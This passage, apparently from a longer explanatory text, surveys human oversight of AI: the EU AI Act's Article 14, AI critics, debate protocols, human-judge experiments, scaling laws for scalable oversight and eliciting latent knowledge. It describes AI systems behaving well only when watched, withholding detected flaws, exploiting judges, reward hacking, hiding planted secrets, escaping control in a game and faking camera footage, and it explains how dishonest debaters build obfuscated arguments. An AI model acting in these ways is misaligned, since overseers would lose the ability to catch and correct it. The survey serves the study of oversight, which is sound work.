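The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
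- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The requirement is mostly about understanding the system. It doesn't oblige overseers to work out how the system reached a particular recommendation, or to refuse recommendations they can't understand. The article goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

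Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

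A bank's credit-scoring system will fall under the earlier date. Its overseers will have to be able to interpret its output and overrule it. An employee who can do both could still read the two summaries of the teacher's finances, find them clear, and not realise that the tone of each depended on her nationality.

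## Giving human reviewers help from AI

That employee might need only a hint. If a second AI system showed the employee both summaries and pointed out that one praised the same figures the other warned about, the employee could confirm the problem in a minute.

Leike, who doubted that people can tell all good research proposals from bad ones by themselves, hoped that they could judge well enough with help of this kind. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, sorts tasks by how much help the reviewer needs:

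1. People can reliably judge level 1 tasks alone, so developers can train a system on them with ordinary human feedback.
2. People can judge level 2 tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level 1 tasks. Writing a large program is an example, if the assistant points out possible bugs and people can confirm them.
3. Level 3 tasks need an assistant trained on level 2 tasks, and so on upwards.

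A research proposal passes at level 2 if it has no flaw that people could confirm once somebody pointed it out. Leike thought this much would already be very useful. But the assistants soon have to do things that people can't check directly, so people need some way to know when to trust them. A system might also become better than people at telling which level a task belongs to, and behave well only where somebody could catch it misbehaving, a problem Leike had no solution to.

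### What a critic can and cannot settle

A critic is an AI system that writes criticisms of a plan. Reviewers can then judge whether each criticism identifies a real flaw, instead of whether the plan has any flaw. This helps because confirming a flaw is easier than ruling out every flaw, and one confirmed flaw is enough to reject the plan.

Reviewers learn much less when a critic reports no flaws, because it may have missed a flaw or detected one without reporting it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders, Leike and colleagues found signs that language models detect flaws that they can't or don't express as criticisms.

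In the same study, people who read AI-written criticisms of a summary found more of its flaws than people who didn't. This was true of summaries written by AI systems or by people, and of summaries in which people had deliberately planted a subtle flaw.

A good test of assisted review would use real tasks that people can't judge alone, but then nobody knows the right verdicts. To deal with this, researchers can add a flaw to a real answer, so that they know of at least one. They can then show reviewers either the original or the altered version, with or without AI help, and count how often the reviewers find the flaw. One listener at Leike's talk objected that an assistant might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of flaws.

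Even a correct criticism can be hard to confirm. If the only proof of a bug is a complicated test, the reviewer may need a second assistant to look for bugs in the test. A critic rewarded for convincing people may also learn to invent flaws that sound real, which would lead reviewers to reject good plans. So someone has to answer the critic, and in a debate a second AI system does this.

### Debate and the division of a question

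Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and the winner earns a reward. The proposal depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater works through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second picks out a step that uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) and says that the library doesn't behave as the first assumes. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different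 version from the one documented. The judge now has to check only a version number, which doesn't require understanding the program.

Debate divides a question into parts, and those parts into smaller parts, until each is simple enough for a person to judge. If every question splits into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions. A debate follows only one branch, so the judge answers only one of them. The opponent chooses the branch, and an honest opponent will choose one that leads to a mistake in the argument.

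In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that includes working out who will win a complicated board game. But perfect play may take unlimited computing power, which the debaters don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even if the system reached the answer quickly. The debaters therefore have to know which parts of the argument to explore.

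### An argument that is wrong somewhere

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that when people played all the roles, dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers found answers to most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the rules could prevent this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since.

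They found no way to counter one trick, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion that both debaters know contains an error, but neither can locate it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes. The debaters argue about whether the number has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says that it does, and cites a fast test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, together with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues as follows:

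1. If the number had such factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root.
2. There is no factor below X.
3. There is no factor between X and the square root.
4. So the number has no such factors.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that neither side can tell where the factor lies. Either step 2 or step 3 must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. If the honest debater guesses which range holds the factor, the dishonest one splits that range in two and repeats the argument. After ten guesses, the chance that the remaining range still contains the factor is about 1 in 1,000, and narrowing the range to a single number takes roughly a thousand splits.

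The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest argument contains a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks is correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost always correct if it comes from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater can explain why a mistake in a short proof should be easier to find than a factor of a huge number. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs, and saw no easy way to tell these from honest arguments. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports their answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many false claims to build on, without knowing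 which ones they are.

Honest arguments were long as well. Two already had about 30 claims when the researchers had expanded less than half of each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. The researchers concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to still hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. Approving a care plan that works only if thousands of changes to rotas, routes and medicines all fit together would be one such decision.

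### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new kind of debate to deal with this. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to estimate where it might be. One system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator says how likely each answer is, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
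2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the question is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the question into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among those claims.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the question itself. If it differs from the estimator's earlier one, the prover gains if it bet on the right direction and loses if it bet on the wrong one, in proportion to the size of the mismatch.
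5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that claim as the new question.
6. In the last round, the prover makes one more bet of this kind, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover gains or loses by how far off the estimator was.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so a prover who has been honest throughout can recover all earlier losses once the truth comes out.

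Take RSA-2048 again, with a prover who falsely says that it has no factors and splits the possible ones into ten ranges. The estimator runs the fast test and knows that a factor exists, but not where. It can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that there is no chance of all ten being empty. These estimates are consistent. Suppose the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low. If the range is empty, the prover gains 0.1, and if it holds the factor, the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

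0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover earns nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

The main theorem compares an honest prover with a dishonest one. Let d be the number of rounds of splitting, and call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. The theorem has two parts:

- On nearly all questions, an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
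- For every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly.

A smaller η requires an estimator with more computing power, but η can be made as small as we like. A prover who is right 70% of the time can therefore count on at most about 70% of the reward a fully honest prover gets, so training should favour honesty.

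Stability is a serious restriction. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the conclusion is that most are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. But suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 100 steps that must all be right. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. A dishonest estimator can give each step of a correct chain a 99% chance of being right and still deny the conclusion, and the honest prover gains almost nothing by pointing to any one step. The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. In the terms of the approval test, it avoids false approvals but produces false rejections. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical steps, where the conclusion depends on every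 step, and keeping debate for claims with many independent pieces of evidence.

The theorem also assumes that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim correctly. The computing power the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split, so three claims give a factor of about 500 and ten give about a billion. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the right answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

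The June 2025 preprint of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the original version in plain language. Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples in her own report, where the honest arguments were fragile too. Irving added that both debaters need similar knowledge, because a prover who knows far more could make arguments that the estimator can't counter.

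Charlie Steiner asked what happens if the human judge is biased, for example towards anything that sounds positive. Irving called this a big issue and said that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds this kind of research, lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate. The theorem assumes that the judge answers the last small question correctly. If that question is whether an outcome preserves what people care about, a mistaken judge will reward the wrong debater even if everything else works.

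The guarantee also applies to an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that any single verdict is right. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore focuses on low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does serious harm. Even there, the safety case requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and some assurance that the debaters try hard enough to find the best arguments.

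### What happened when people judged debates

In experiments up to 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it didn't reliably beat asking the judge to answer directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Roughly half the judges started with a correct general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Some judges chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true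 statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second choice after a debate and in the weighted vote were statistically significant. The improvement on related points was not.

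These judges did much better than with a single adviser, but they still didn't do well. Random guessing gets 50%, and the debate group happened to start below that. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, so the margin of error on the 57.6% is about ten points either way. Debate clearly improved on their first guesses, but it is less clear that it made them better than chance. At 57.6% accuracy, a judge's choice raises the odds that a statement is true from even to 1.36 to one, which is about 0.4 bits of evidence. The weighted vote gives about 0.9 bits, and approval by the imaginary panel that approved 80% of good plans and 5% of bad ones gives four.

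More confident judges were right more often. Among those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of all judges. A reviewer who required that much confidence before approving a plan would send most plans back. Letting the judges talk to one another before the final answer barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

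*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result. Its human judges, some of whom distrusted mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were correct 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

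Carro and colleagues got uneven results when they had AI systems do the judging instead of people. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% and lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, an outnumbered copy switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered models switched more often when they were wrong.

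In real reviews, people usually know which answer the AI system prefers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters by giving 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers were correct on exactly three of every four questions. People got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting all its answers.

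Reading arguments for both sides first made people less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The models were from 2023, but better models may make the problem worse. If a system is right 99% of the time, people have little reason to doubt it and few chances to practise catching its mistakes.

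These studies test debate as an aid to judges. Developers could also train systems on the judges' decisions, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes for AI judges, but this would again select systems for winning approval. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study found less reward hacking in systems trained by debate than in those trained on ordinary AI feedback. Another found that debate training made systems better at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

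### Weak overseers and strong systems

Leike's levels depend on each assistant being good enough to help with the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI systems play four games in which one side acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat the oversight.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer wins with probability

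1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins one game in eleven. But the researchers treated skill at a particular game separately from general ability, which they measured with ratings from a public site where people compare chatbots. A system that is 400 points weaker in general ability can be much closer to its opponent at spotting lies. For each side of each game, the researchers fitted a line showing how skill rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer is 400 points weaker in general ability.

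| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two stronger systems argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who picks sides at random wins Debate half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% is little better than having no oversight. The other three games have much lower rates, but random play almost never wins them, so those rates reflect some skill.

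The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. If ten steps each independently have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game, and success rates still generally fell as the capability gap widened.

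More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests, judges with more general ability did better, while stronger debaters were no more persuasive than weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, but stronger attackers mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. The researchers told the systems to play these roles, and a system with its own aims might behave differently. The percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how well any of them will work.

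### Getting a system to report what it knows

Debate serves a more general goal. If a system recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people what those consequences are. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, called the problem of getting a system to do this "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

In Christiano's story of a plan that takes over the cameras, the system's model of the world includes the fact that the cameras will show false footage, but the reviewers see only that footage. Suppose developers train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions using the system's internal workings. They can train it only on situations where they know the right answers. Let t(s) be the answer about a situation s that is correct according to the system's model of the world, and h(s)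 the answer that a person would give after watching the video. One possible reporter gives t(s), and another gives h(s) by predicting the person's answer.

People can label all of the developers' training examples correctly, so t(s) = h(s) on every one and both reporters get perfect marks. The reporters differ only in situations where the video would fool people, which are the situations where a reporter is needed. Adding more examples that people can label doesn't help, and the developers can't correctly label the situations where the video would fool them.

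Even a much better form of debate wouldn't fully solve this. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes notes that a system may have learned things that can't be shown by any argument people could follow. A model trained on enormous amounts of text in two languages may translate a sentence correctly without being able to prove the translation is right to someone who speaks only one of them.

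Researchers have had some success with simpler versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. Several techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret. One of the best was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. But the researchers had planted the secrets, so they knew when the auditor was right, and each secret was simple enough for anyone to understand.

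ARC itself now works mostly on a more basic problem. A researcher there, writing personally, describes the aim as estimating from a network's internal structure how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen in tests. The rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on samples. ARC doesn't yet know how to describe the structure that training adds to a network, and the researcher says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

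Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of ARC's work closest to ELK, would show whether an output looks good for the right reasons. It could distinguish a plan that makes residents happy from one that makes the cameras show happy residents. The same researcher reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC's overall plan also requires an exact function that scores outputs or states of the world, and the group has spent very little time on where that function would come from.

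### Questions that no experiment will answer

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check has a score, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder to check, but people can use experiments and formal methods such as proof, and they have a good record of telling good work from bad. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, lacks these checks. People judge it by thinking and arguing, and they don't get to see the answer afterwards. Carlsmith considers the human record here fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy and politics persist in a way they rarely do in physics.

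Even with help from AI, human reviewers may not be able to judge a plan well. Carlsmith imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate a new result in string theory. They would be badly placed to judge it even if they divided the question into small parts and listened to AI systems debate each one. Physicists might be in the same position if the result came from a system far more capable than they are. Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems that are only as good as the best human experts, and suggests automating experimental alignment research first. That research could test which forms of assisted review work before anyone relies on them for conceptual questions.

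Plans to preserve human values contain all these kinds of question. Suppose a city's care plan gives each resident one regular nurse and puts sensors in every home to detect falls. A computer can prove that the rota covers every shift, and a trial in a few districts can show whether the sensors reduce injuries. But someone also has to decide whether residents would still be living the kind of life they care about while sensors monitor them at home, and how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent a broken hip.

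AI systems can help with that last question too. They can describe what residents in the trial said, find considerations the reviewers overlooked and argue both sides. Leike hopes machines will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so people only have to express their preferences. But the experiments with human judges measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and nobody can calculate the accuracy of a judge who decides that privacy matters more. The city could ask the residents again in ten years, but by then they might have got used to the sensors. The reviewers would then have to decide whether the plan had preserved what the residents cared about or changed it.
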